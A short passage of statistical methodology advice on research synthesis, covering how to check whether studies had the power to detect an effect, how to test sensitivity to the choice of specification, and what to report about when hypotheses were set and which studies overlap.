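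Readers also need to judge whether the studies could have found the effect. The analyst can give each study's noncentrality under a plausible effect size, chosen without looking at that study's result, and flag studies with values below about 0.4 when the alternative is the unconstrained hypothesis. Repeating the calculation under another defensible specification, such as separate items instead of a scale score, shows whether the verdict depends on that choice. The analyst should also report when they fixed the hypotheses, which hypotheses came from data in the synthesis, and which studies share participants or methods.
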